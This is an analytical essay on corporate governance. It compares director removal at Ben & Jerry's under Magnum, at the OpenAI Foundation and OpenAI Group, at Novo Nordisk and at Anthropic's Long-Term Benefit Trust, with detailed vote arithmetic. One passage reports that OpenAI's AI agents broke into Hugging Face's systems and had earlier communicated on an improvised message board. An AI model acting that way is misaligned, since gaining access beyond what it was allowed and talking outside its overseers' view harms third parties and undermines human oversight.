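Much of the detail about what followed comes from the directors' side. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2026), filed by the directors and the charity that the brand funds, describes an offer made on October 10, 2025, which Mittal refused. If she resigned and the board gave up its lawsuit, Unilever would give her a prominent position in a nonprofit that it would fund with millions of dollars. If she didn't, Unilever would publish allegations against her in the prospectus for Magnum, the ice cream business it was about to spin off.

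On November 4, Magnum told US securities regulators that, after investigations by external advisers, it believed the chair, Mittal, "no longer meets the criteria" to serve, Just Food reported. The directors replied that one of the law firms involved had helped organize an earlier audit aimed at her, and that Unilever had called the main allegation slander in 2021. Magnum's opinion did not remove her, because the merger agreement gave the owner no right to dismiss a Class I director for not meeting its criteria.

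Magnum separated from Unilever on December 6 and took over Ben & Jerry's. The directors said Magnum adopted new eligibility rules late on Friday, December 12, added them to the company's articles of incorporation on Sunday and applied them on Monday. FoodNavigator's *Ben and Jerry’s removes three board members following introduction of new rules* (2025) reports that the rules barred the re-election of anyone who had served more than nine years, a limit the company said matched the Magnum group's governance model. Mittal had to leave immediately. Two other directors, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, could stay until the end of the year.

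Three more directors had to complete training, accept the new rules and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge" by December 23 or face removal, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On December 11, the Class I directors nominated Chris Miller, a former head of the brand's social mission. Magnum's chief executive, Peter ter Kulve, welcomed him to the board the next day and called the appointment "excellent news". Magnum later rejected Miller and told the directors that they had not shown how they had checked his eligibility under the new rules.

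By January 1, 2026, the board consisted of the Class U director and the chief executive, both chosen by the owner. A new quorum rule let them meet without any independent director. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) said six of the eight directors had "stepped down", but the directors' lawyers called it a purge. The difference matters in court because the merger agreement restricts removal but lets directors resign.

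Once every Class I director was gone, nobody in the class was left to name replacements either. During the short period before the merger closed, the remaining directors could choose three outsiders if no independent directors were left, but the permanent rules contain no such backup. Magnum told *The Wall Street Journal* that it would appoint an independent chair, who would then appoint the other independent directors. The former directors consider this another breach, because the agreement lets only Class I directors choose Class I candidates.

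### Whether disqualification counts as removal

Magnum called its changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with governance across its business, in a statement quoted in Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) tries to rebut Magnum's arguments that it had amended the bylaws properly, that the amendments codified existing requirements, and that the directors had waived their objections. The waiver argument seems to rest on earlier bylaw changes in 2022, which did not include term limits.

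The directors argue that disqualifying a director amounts to removal. They rely on Conopco's promise that it "shall not otherwise remove" a director without a request from most of the class. They also cite *Kent v. Quicksilver Mining Co.*, an 1879 New York decision that a company cannot change its bylaws to infringe a right already secured by contract. They add that the term limit cannot explain why all the independent directors had to leave, because most had served less than nine years.

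The directors seem to have the better argument on the wording. The agreement makes each one-year term subject to "earlier removal, death or resignation" and does not mention disqualification. Even a rule that only prevented re-election would conflict with Conopco's duty to elect the candidates the class named. *Kim v. FemtoMetrix* helps Magnum less than it appears to, because the parties there had amended the voting agreement itself, whereas Magnum insists that the merger agreement remains unchanged.

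Magnum's position is stronger on conduct than on length of service. The agreement requires every director to "agree to abide by" Unilever's code of business conduct, so an owner could reasonably ask directors to sign one. But that duty does not explain a nine-year limit, and the agreement does not make breaching the code or refusing to sign a new one grounds for losing the seat. The directors also say the new code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media.

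California bars nonprofits from using a new qualification to end a director's current term early. That rule would have settled part of the Ben & Jerry's dispute, but it doesn't apply because Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont business corporation.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, has not decided whether the new rules breached the agreement. According to benjerry1, a newsletter that supports the former directors, he refused in April 2026 to stop a board meeting from going ahead without them, but said Unilever had probably breached the agreement. A remark at a preliminary hearing would not decide the case.

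On August 21 the judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, as Mishra (2026) reported in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*. He ruled that neither the Class I directors nor the Foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. In his opinion, quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026), he acknowledged that this limit is "in tension" with the board's authority over the mission. But the agreement listed all the directors' powers, and a right to sue for the company was not among them.

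In practice, only people Magnum controls can now decide whether Ben & Jerry's sues Magnum. The former directors can still challenge the eligibility rules in their own right, and Magnum had already conceded that each could contest his or her own removal. A dispute over a 2022 settlement payment also survives. Castel made Magnum the principal defendant in place of Unilever.

In a separate case, Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in California in March 2026, alleging that it had tried to frighten her into leaving voluntarily (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*). Magnum has since accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior as chair (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). On October 28 the California judge said he was unlikely to dismiss her claims and was inclined to send the case to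 New York (Eslinger, 2026, *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY*).

### What a negotiated exit costs and buys

If Mittal had accepted the offer she describes, the lawsuit over the brand's mission would have ended. The public might have seen only a short announcement that she was leaving to run a nonprofit, without learning that the job was part of the deal. This is the worst kind of negotiated exit because the director receives a personal benefit for giving up a claim that belongs to the organization.

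Even an exit without such a bargain can leave little on the public record. OpenAI did not explain in its statement about Summers whether the board thought his conduct disqualified him, or whether it would have removed him if he had stayed. The statement therefore provides no standard for a future director in similar trouble. The dispute at Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, has put the terms of the agreement and much private correspondence into court records. Lawyers drafting similar agreements can also learn from Castel's August ruling to give the independent directors an express right to sue on the company's behalf.

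The fight has also been slow. Almost a year after the new rules took effect, no court had decided whether they were valid, and Ben & Jerry's had been operating without the directors the agreement was supposed to protect. By contrast, Summers's seat was empty two days after he announced his withdrawal from public life, and no lawsuit followed. When colleagues have lost confidence in a director for reasons unrelated to the mission, a quick departure is probably more useful than a court ruling.

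A negotiated exit can also settle who replaces the departing director, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. At Ben & Jerry's, the remaining Class I directors would have had the right to name Mittal's successor if she alone had resigned. Giving up one seat to keep the other six might have been a reasonable bargain for the mission, but only if the owner's promise to leave the rest of the board alone was enforceable. The directors already had a similar promise in the merger agreement.

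Publishing the reasons for a negotiated exit and its terms would preserve much of what is lost when the deal is private. An exit agreed with an attorney general may leave a public document, but directors who negotiate among themselves will produce one only if they insist on it, and the person leaving often wants silence as much as those who stay.

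## When a nonprofit parent can remove the company's directors

The OpenAI Foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors because it holds the company's Class N stock. It doesn't have to rely on a promise about how an owner will vote its shares, as the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's did. But other stockholders can also remove directors, and most of the people who would use the Foundation's power also sit on the company's board.

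### Who can remove an OpenAI Group director

Under the October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation has an exclusive right to appoint the company's directors, but its right to remove them is not exclusive. Summaries often describe both rights as exclusive. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) makes the same distinction between them as the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. OpenAI may have encouraged the confusion by describing special rights "held solely" by the Foundation to appoint all the directors and replace them at any time. That description is accurate, but it doesn't rule out removal by someone else.

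According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Article V of the company's certificate of incorporation lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Without the Foundation, the other stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no amendments to the certificate between the restructuring and September 2026.

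The two-thirds rule departs from Delaware's default in section 141(k), under which only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. The rule takes away part of the Foundation's control if it covers removal without cause. If it covers only removal for cause, it protects directors, because a simple majority of the stock could otherwise remove them. Not For Private Gain treats the rule as a loss of control and doesn't mention any requirement of cause.

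The Foundation can remove the company's directors much more easily than the other stockholders can, because its board can decide on a removal at a meeting, while they would have to organize a vote. The Foundation keeps this power as long as it holds its Class N stock, which only its board can decide to give up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares or to change its certificate or bylaws in a way that would disproportionately harm the Class N holder.

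### The votes needed when the Foundation objects

Suppose investors want to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against removal, the other holders have the remaining 74%. Removal requires 66.7% of all votes, so about 90% of the other holders' votes (66.7 ÷ 74) must favor it.

Investors trying to remove the director would need Microsoft, which held roughly 27%, because everyone else besides the Foundation together held only 47%. Even with Microsoft, they would need about 84% of that remaining stake. The Foundation could block the removal by finding allies with slightly more than 7% of the company.

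The Foundation's share will shrink if OpenAI Group sells new stock and the Foundation does not buy any. If *f* is the Foundation's share of the votes, removal requires ⅔ ÷ (1 − *f*) of the other votes.

| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of the other votes needed to remove | Allies the Foundation needs to block removal |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90.1% | 7.4% of all votes |
| 23% | 86.6% | 10.4% |
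| 20% | 83.3% | 13.4% |
| 15% | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 23.4% |

Dilution weakens the Foundation's ability to protect a director quite slowly. Even at 10%, investors would need nearly three-quarters of the other votes.

These figures assume that the Foundation's ordinary shares count in the vote. Not For Private Gain makes the same assumption when it argues that the 26% stake would hinder activist shareholders. OpenAI says that all equity holders now own the same type of stock, but it is describing how they share in the company's growth, so their voting rights could still differ.

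The memorandum with California requires the Foundation's approval for new stock that can vote in director elections, but exempts Class B shares issued in an acquisition. The exemption would be pointless if Class B shares could never vote on directors. They may have a vote on removal, or a vote that applies only if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock.

If the Foundation's ordinary shares did not count, investors would need two-thirds of the remaining 74%, or about 49% of the whole company, to remove a director. Microsoft would have more than a third of the votes that counted, so it could block a removal by itself. A director whom other investors wanted to remove would then depend on Microsoft instead of the Foundation for protection.

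### Removing a director without choosing the successor

OpenAI Group had nine directors by September 2026, so the other stockholders could remove at most three in twelve months. Only the Foundation could fill the empty seats.

In the earlier example, a profitable AI model did badly on safety tests. Five directors vote to hold it back and four vote to release it. Angry investors then win the necessary two-thirds vote and remove three of the five. The company's board now favors release by four votes to two, until the Foundation appoints three more directors. The three who were removed are still directors of the Foundation, so they can help choose their successors. Not For Private Gain describes no rule against reappointing the same people. If the Foundation reappointed them, the investors would have to wait out the twelve months and win the vote again.

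The investors might not get the model released in the meantime either. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and its members are Foundation directors, whom the company's stockholders cannot remove.

The stockholders' power still has some value as a threat. A director may resign quietly rather than lose a public vote in which 90% of outside investors vote against them, and the Foundation may choose a more agreeable successor to avoid a repeat. Not For Private Gain raises concerns about this kind of pressure on directors who put the mission first. It treats the one-third limit as essential because, without it, stockholders could cancel the Foundation's right to appoint directors by immediately removing each new one.

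But investors who can agree that widely probably have more effective forms of pressure, such as refusing to put more money into a company that needs enormous amounts of it. In November 2023 investors had no votes, but the directors who had dismissed Altman still came under heavy pressure to reverse their decision.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight directors of the Foundation. Seven of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board: Bret Taylor; Sam Altman; Adam D'Angelo; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an investor; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Taylor chairs both boards. The eighth director, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In July David Vélez, who runs the digital bank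 Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026).

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name the second of the directors it had promised the two attorneys general would sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. On September 9, Paul Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He led alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The Foundation confirmed that he would be only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

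Christiano's appointment satisfies the promise as Delaware worded it, that at least two Foundation directors would not serve on the company's board. California's wording instead refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. If "current" means as of October 2025, an existing director should have left the company's board. OpenAI seemed to read it that way when it wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means at the time of the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The Foundation linked his appointment to the 2025 commitments in general terms but did not claim that it met this one.

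The reading makes little difference to who controls a removal. With Christiano, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. If everyone attends, removing a company director takes six votes. Only Kolter and Christiano don't sit on the company's board, so at least four votes must come from directors who do. If one of the nine had left the company's board instead and nobody new had joined, the Foundation would have had ten directors, eight of them on both boards. A removal would still have needed six votes, at least four of them from people on both boards.

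Four of the nine could vote to remove one colleague, but the Foundation could not replace the company's entire board unless at least four of its members voted to remove themselves. A parent's removal power is most useful when the whole subsidiary board has gone wrong, which is also when the overlap weakens that power most.

Christiano at least has no obvious reason to go along with the others. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining. But an independent-minded director with one vote in eleven can mostly just try to persuade the others and object if that fails.

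### Dismissing the chief executive

In October 2025 OpenAI made it harder for the company's directors to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that the new bylaws require a vote of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was previously enough. The comparison comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert witness in *Musk v. Altman*, but a voting threshold leaves little room for partisan interpretation.

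OpenAI Group has eight directors who are not employees, so six would have to vote to dismiss Altman and three could prevent it. Under the earlier rule, dismissal would have needed six of the Foundation's eleven directors. The required share has risen from 55% to 75%. Altman no longer has a vote on his own dismissal, and Kolter and Christiano do not have one either.

The new rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Four directors voted to dismiss him, including all three of the board's non-employees. The rule would matter on a larger, divided board. If five of today's eight voted to remove Altman, they would have enough votes under a simple majority but would be one short under the new rule.

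Those five might still be able to dismiss Altman by using their votes at the Foundation. All of them sit on its board, and with the vote of either Kolter or Christiano they would have the six votes needed to remove one of Altman's three supporters from the company's board. That would leave seven non-employee directors, and five of seven is more than two-thirds. Altman also has a vote at the Foundation, and if he, his three supporters, Kolter and Christiano voted together, they could remove the directors who wanted to dismiss him.

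The bylaw therefore gives the two Foundation-only directors more influence over a divided board than its wording suggests. They can't vote directly on the chief executive, but they may decide which directors can. It might be even simpler for the five to repeal the bylaw, if a majority of the company's directors can do that. At the Sudan Relief Fund, a majority could have changed the rule protecting directors from removal.

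### The critics' case and OpenAI's

Not For Private Gain considers the overlap between the two boards a greater threat to the Foundation's control than the stockholders' two-thirds vote. If the directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, it argues, the power to appoint and remove becomes "effectively meaningless". The power might even protect the directors it was meant to check, since directors whom only they themselves can replace have little to fear from a large investor such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit while Musk was trying to buy the business. The report described such rights as a common way to entrench founders.

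The two attorneys general required directors who serve on both boards to attend yearly training about their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so an employee of the company is helping to teach its directors when to put the Foundation first. Training may clear up confusion about which duty applies, but it will not do much for a director who finds it awkward to vote against a colleague.

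The company's board also decides which of its members count as independent. Altman is the only employee on the board, so it can easily meet the formal requirement for a majority of independent directors. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are important enough as customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. A bank's chief executive may find it harder to support a delay that would disrupt the bank's plans, even if a software contract alone is unlikely to compromise their judgment.

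The Foundation's directors also need to know what the company is doing before they can decide whether to remove anyone. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to give away money, but Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As early as May, the company had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee before the break-in.

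OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together. In its May letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) presented the decision to keep the nonprofit in control as the result of talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Its original plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with no more control than any minority stockholder. Another, practical argument for having the same people on both boards is that they see the company's plans and problems directly, while a separate parent board depends on what the company chooses to report. At a company whose staff took weeks to understand the significance of the message board, directors further from the business might have learned even less.

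OpenAI can also point out that the Foundation can stop a dangerous release without removing anybody. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. This is the best evidence that the Foundation has real influence. But Kolter does not sit on the company's board, so his experience supports separating the two boards more than it supports keeping the overlap.

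Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticize the structure from the investors' side. They think people who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little, hurting both investors and their own mission. Their examples are OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman and the attempt by Ben & Jerry's independent directors to end sales in Israeli settlements, which ended with those sales continuing indefinitely. They classify the OpenAI Foundation's directors as "fully insulated" because investors cannot remove them.

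The two-thirds rule does not change that classification much. Investors can remove some of the company's directors, but they cannot remove the Foundation's directors or take away its Class N stock. Not For Private Gain objects that the rule gives investors too much power. The arithmetic supports Fried and Reiter's view that the power is weak, because using it requires about 90% of outside investors and the Foundation chooses the replacements. Their broader warning rests on only two companies, as they acknowledge, and one had worked without open conflict for about twenty years.

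### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead, O'Brien reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). That fall, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

A listing would not by itself take away the Foundation's Class N stock, but it would probably dilute its ordinary shares. Not For Private Gain put the value of the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. With the company valued at $852 billion, that suggests a stake of about 23%, though the two figures may be from different dates. The funding round under discussion that fall, about $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, would reduce the stake by about half a percentage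 point. If a listing then added new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation would own about 20%.

At that level, removing a director over the Foundation's objection would take 83% of the other votes, down from 90%. Removal might still become harder in practice, because small investors often do not vote. If the rule counts every share, as Delaware's default rule on removal does, not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. If the Foundation held 20% and the holders of another 10% did not vote, about 95% of the remaining votes would have to favor removal.

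A stock market listing could also make it easier for hostile investors to organize. An activist fund can buy shares on the open market and campaign publicly, and large institutions that own stock in many companies are used to voting on such campaigns. At present, an investor who wants to challenge the board has to win over Microsoft first, and Microsoft has a commercial relationship with OpenAI to protect.

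The greater risk to the Foundation is a change to the share classes in preparation for the listing. Bankers and new investors may ask for ordinary voting rights, and the Foundation's board could agree. The memorandum with California requires the Foundation's approval for most new stock that can vote in director elections. It also requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the Foundation consents to a material reduction in its Class N rights. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that wants to raise the money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

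### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

The OpenAI Foundation does not appear to have removed any of the company's directors. In Denmark, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, has shown how quickly such a power can work. Through its investment company, Novo Holdings, the foundation owns about 28% of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk's shares but has about 77% of the votes, because its A shares carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded B shares.

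By 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the American market for obesity drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The company replaced its chief executive that summer. Its board, chaired by Helge Lund, then proposed adding a few directors with new expertise while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted much more extensive change. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the drugmaker, said the board had been too slow to recognize what was happening in the United States.

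On October 21 Novo Nordisk announced that the two sides had failed to agree and that Lund and the six other independent directors would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting on November 14. Sørensen became chair at that meeting. Kasim Kutay, who ran Novo Holdings, was the only shareholder-elected director who stayed on. The employee-elected directors also kept their seats.

Lund and his colleagues left without shareholders having to vote them out. They had no realistic chance of winning an election against an owner with 77% of the votes, and leaving voluntarily let them avoid a public defeat. The change took 24 days from the announcement. They disagreed with the owner about how much of the board to replace, and the owner did not need to accuse anyone of misconduct.

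The OpenAI Foundation owns a similar share of its company but could act even faster, because its Class N stock lets it appoint every company director without a general vote of stockholders. However, nine of the foundation's eleven directors would be judging a board they sit on, whereas Sørensen was not on Novo Nordisk's board when he judged it. Novo Nordisk has since moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement. Sørensen now chairs both the foundation and the company, as Taylor does at OpenAI, so if the drugmaker's new board performs badly, the person best placed to demand its removal will be its own chair.

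The dispute in Denmark was also about commercial performance, and the foundation wanted what most other shareholders presumably wanted. Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk from their group of companies with a severe built-in conflict because the foundation's mission is closely aligned with investors' interests. A foundation can more easily replace a board for selling too little than for selling something dangerous, since the second decision would reduce the value of its own shares. The OpenAI Foundation has the same financial interest, and it also holds a warrant that will give it more stock if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

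## When a trust can remove directors, and who can remove the trustees

Anthropic's trustees avoid the OpenAI Foundation's main weakness. None of them sits on the company's board, so they never have to vote on themselves or on directors they work beside. But they can remove fewer directors on their own than most descriptions of the trust suggest, and stockholders can change or end the trust if enough of them agree.

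### How the Class T share works

The trust holds one share of Class T stock, which has no vote on ordinary stockholder business. It held 1,000 shares until Anthropic combined them in September 2026, according to loops. The share's main use is to elect and remove the "Class T directors," according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Under Delaware's rule for directors elected by one class of stock, only the trust can remove them without cause.

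A private contract may have limited that freedom before the share sale. loops noticed that Anthropic's charter referred to an unpublished "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently signed. Such contracts often commit the parties to vote for particular people, though they commonly end when a company lists its shares.

Other companies have given a trust this kind of power. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where a family trust holds stock that elects most of the board. The family has money in the newspaper, but Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

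The trust gained its seats gradually. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. John Morley, a Yale law professor, and other lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would begin with one of five seats and end with three.

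Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, suspected from the timing that the appointment was late. The second was Reed Hastings, the chairman of Netflix, who joined in May 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025), the board then had five members, so the trust had chosen two of them. The trust had nobody to remove until May 2024, because it can remove only the directors in its own seats.

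Anthropic's ordinary shares, called Class A, have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the company and existing stockholders sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the buyers got roughly 5% of it, but the sale did not include the Class T share.

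### The seven seats

By October 2026 the board had seven seats. The table shows who held each seat just before the share sale, based on loops, and who elects it now that the company is public.

| Director in October 2026 | Who elected the seat before the share sale | Who elects it now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | Stockholders generally, with 50.1% of the votes held by Founder LLC |
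| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Common stockholders | The same |
| Yasmin Razavi, an investor | Preferred stockholders | The same |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, a former White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Empty since Kreps resigned in May | The trust | The trust, probably with a committee's consent |

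Reports on the prospectus differ about the last row. Reuters counted four seats for the trust, while La Nación counted three, plus the seventh seat, which needs the nominating committee's consent. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority of the authorized board, so the trust must have four of the seven seats. But the company's word "generally" leaves room for an exception. The two counts are consistent if the seventh director is a Class T director who needs the committee's consent.

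The trust can replace three of the seven directors by itself, but it needs the committee's help to replace a fourth, which would make a majority. The empty seat is probably the one with the condition, because directors already fill the trust's other three seats.

The third row shows the biggest change for investors. Before the share sale, holders of preferred stock had their own director, whom the founders could not remove without cause. Now the founders' votes can decide who fills that seat. Anthropic's venture capital investors seem to have given up a guaranteed seat in exchange for shares they can sell.

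### The seat that needs two approvals

The seventh director may have the most secure position on the board, because the trust cannot remove that person without the committee, and the founders cannot do it without the trust. Removal without cause is therefore possible only if both sides want it. This director also has the deciding vote whenever the trust's three directors disagree with the other three.

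That makes the first appointment to the seat important. If the committee rejects the trust's candidate, the seat stays empty and the board has six members. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could normally break a tie. If that rule survived the listing, each refusal would strengthen Dario Amodei's position. The trust would have to find someone the founders could accept, or leave the founders' side with the deciding vote.

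Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, Reuters reported. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company," in which a single holder or group controls the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, so Amodei, a founder, can sit on the committee whose consent the trust needs.

The committee's control may not be permanent. Delaware boards normally choose their committees' members by majority vote. If the seventh director sided with the trust's other three, the four could put new people on the nominating committee, unless the charter or bylaws fix its membership. The founders therefore have good reason to be careful about whom they accept.

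### What the founders' share controls

Founder LLC's single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder business. Its number of votes adjusts when new shares are issued, so they cannot dilute it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to cast those votes. They can elect all three directors whom the trust does not choose. If Anthropic kept Delaware's default rule on removal, the same four can also remove any of those three without cause.

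In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could make it harder to remove directors by a stockholder vote (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*). For the three seats that the founders control, Class A stockholders could not remove a director on their own. Even if every Class A share voted to remove Dario Amodei, that would be only 49.9% of the votes.

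Investors might be able to remove a director if the founders disagreed. Libnanews reports that when no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share generally follows the votes that Class A holders cast, in the same proportions. For example, one founder might abstain while the other six split evenly over removing a director. If holders of 70% of the Class A shares vote, and 60% of those votes favor removal, the Class A votes in favor come to about 21% of the company's total (49.9% × 70% × 60%). The Class F share adds another 30% (50.1% × 60%). That makes 51%, enough to remove the director, although only 42% of the Class A shares supported the removal. A director could therefore be easier to remove when the founders are divided than if the founders had no Class F share, because the Class F votes count in full however few investors vote.

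The founders cannot use this share to remove one of the trust's three directors for a decision they dislike. Removal for cause may be different, because the class rule does not seem to cover it. For example, four founders could perhaps remove Hastings if he betrayed the company's secrets.

In the earlier example, a director votes to hold back a profitable AI model because of its safety tests. The result depends on who elected the director. If the trust alone did, only the trust's objection can have any effect. If the founders' votes did, four founders can end the director's term without giving a reason.

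### Why the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive

The trustees have no vote on who runs Anthropic. If they lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could replace all three directors they control with people who share their concerns, which might take only a day if the candidates were ready. Those three would still need a fourth vote on the seven-member board to remove him, which could come from the seventh director or from one of the directors elected with the founders' votes.

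If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is three to three and the motion fails. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could not cast an extra vote to break a tie if he had a conflict of interest, and he would presumably have one in a vote on his own job. That restriction would not change the result, because a tied motion fails without his extra vote.

The trustees also cannot tell their directors how to vote, because each director owes duties to the company and has to judge the case personally. The new directors might look at the company's records and decide the trustees were wrong. The trustees could then remove them too, but a trust that kept replacing directors until it found some who agreed would have trouble recruiting good candidates.

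If four directors dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would stay on the board unless his fellow founders removed him. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes Founder LLC as giving one vote to each "continuing founder." If that means a founder who still works at Anthropic, he would also lose his say over the Class F share. The remaining six founders could then re-elect him as a director or choose somebody else.

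### When the founders' share ends

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the Class F share after a further 450 days, without paying for it. During that time, about a year and a half in total, one or two people could apparently still direct 50.1% of the votes. According to Libnanews, other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share.

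After that, Class A stockholders elect the three directors outside the trust's control. The planned three-year staggered terms would then begin, and stockholders could remove directors only for cause unless the charter provided otherwise. An investor who bought 60% of the Class A shares would have to wait for terms to end to replace directors without cause. If one of the three seats came up for election each year, the investor would need three annual meetings to fill them all, and the trust's directors would still outnumber the investor's.

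Staggered terms could also weaken the trust. If the charter does not preserve the right to remove Class T directors without cause, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who no longer took the mission seriously. The drafters could easily have avoided this problem, because Delaware law allows a charter to set separate terms for directors elected by one class of stockholders. Libnanews reports that the trust keeps its appointment rights after the founders' share ends, but that does not guarantee the right to remove a director early. The trust will need both rights most at that point. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough founders have left.

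### Who chooses and removes the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Anthropic explained at the time that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the trust is self-perpetuating, like OpenAI's nonprofit board. loops cautions that the unpublished trust agreement could contain further rules for selecting trustees.

The trust has five seats but has often had fewer trustees. In July 2026 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became the fourth. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed the others as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. By October Cuéllar was no longer listed as a trustee. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reported that Stubbs, a Harvard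 physicist, then filled one of the two vacancies, bringing the number back to four. If the trust acts by majority vote, a director stays when the four trustees split evenly over removal.

With such short terms, trustees can remove a colleague by declining to re-elect them. A bishop at the Sudan Relief Fund lost his allies on the board in a similar way, at annual elections that needed only a simple majority. A trustee who wants to remove a popular director has to consider whether enough colleagues agree and whether they will give the trustee another term a few months later.

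The 2023 announcement does not describe how trustees could dismiss a colleague mid-term or list grounds for doing so. Any such terms would be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic still had not published in early October 2026. A court can also remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, but only if someone asks it to.

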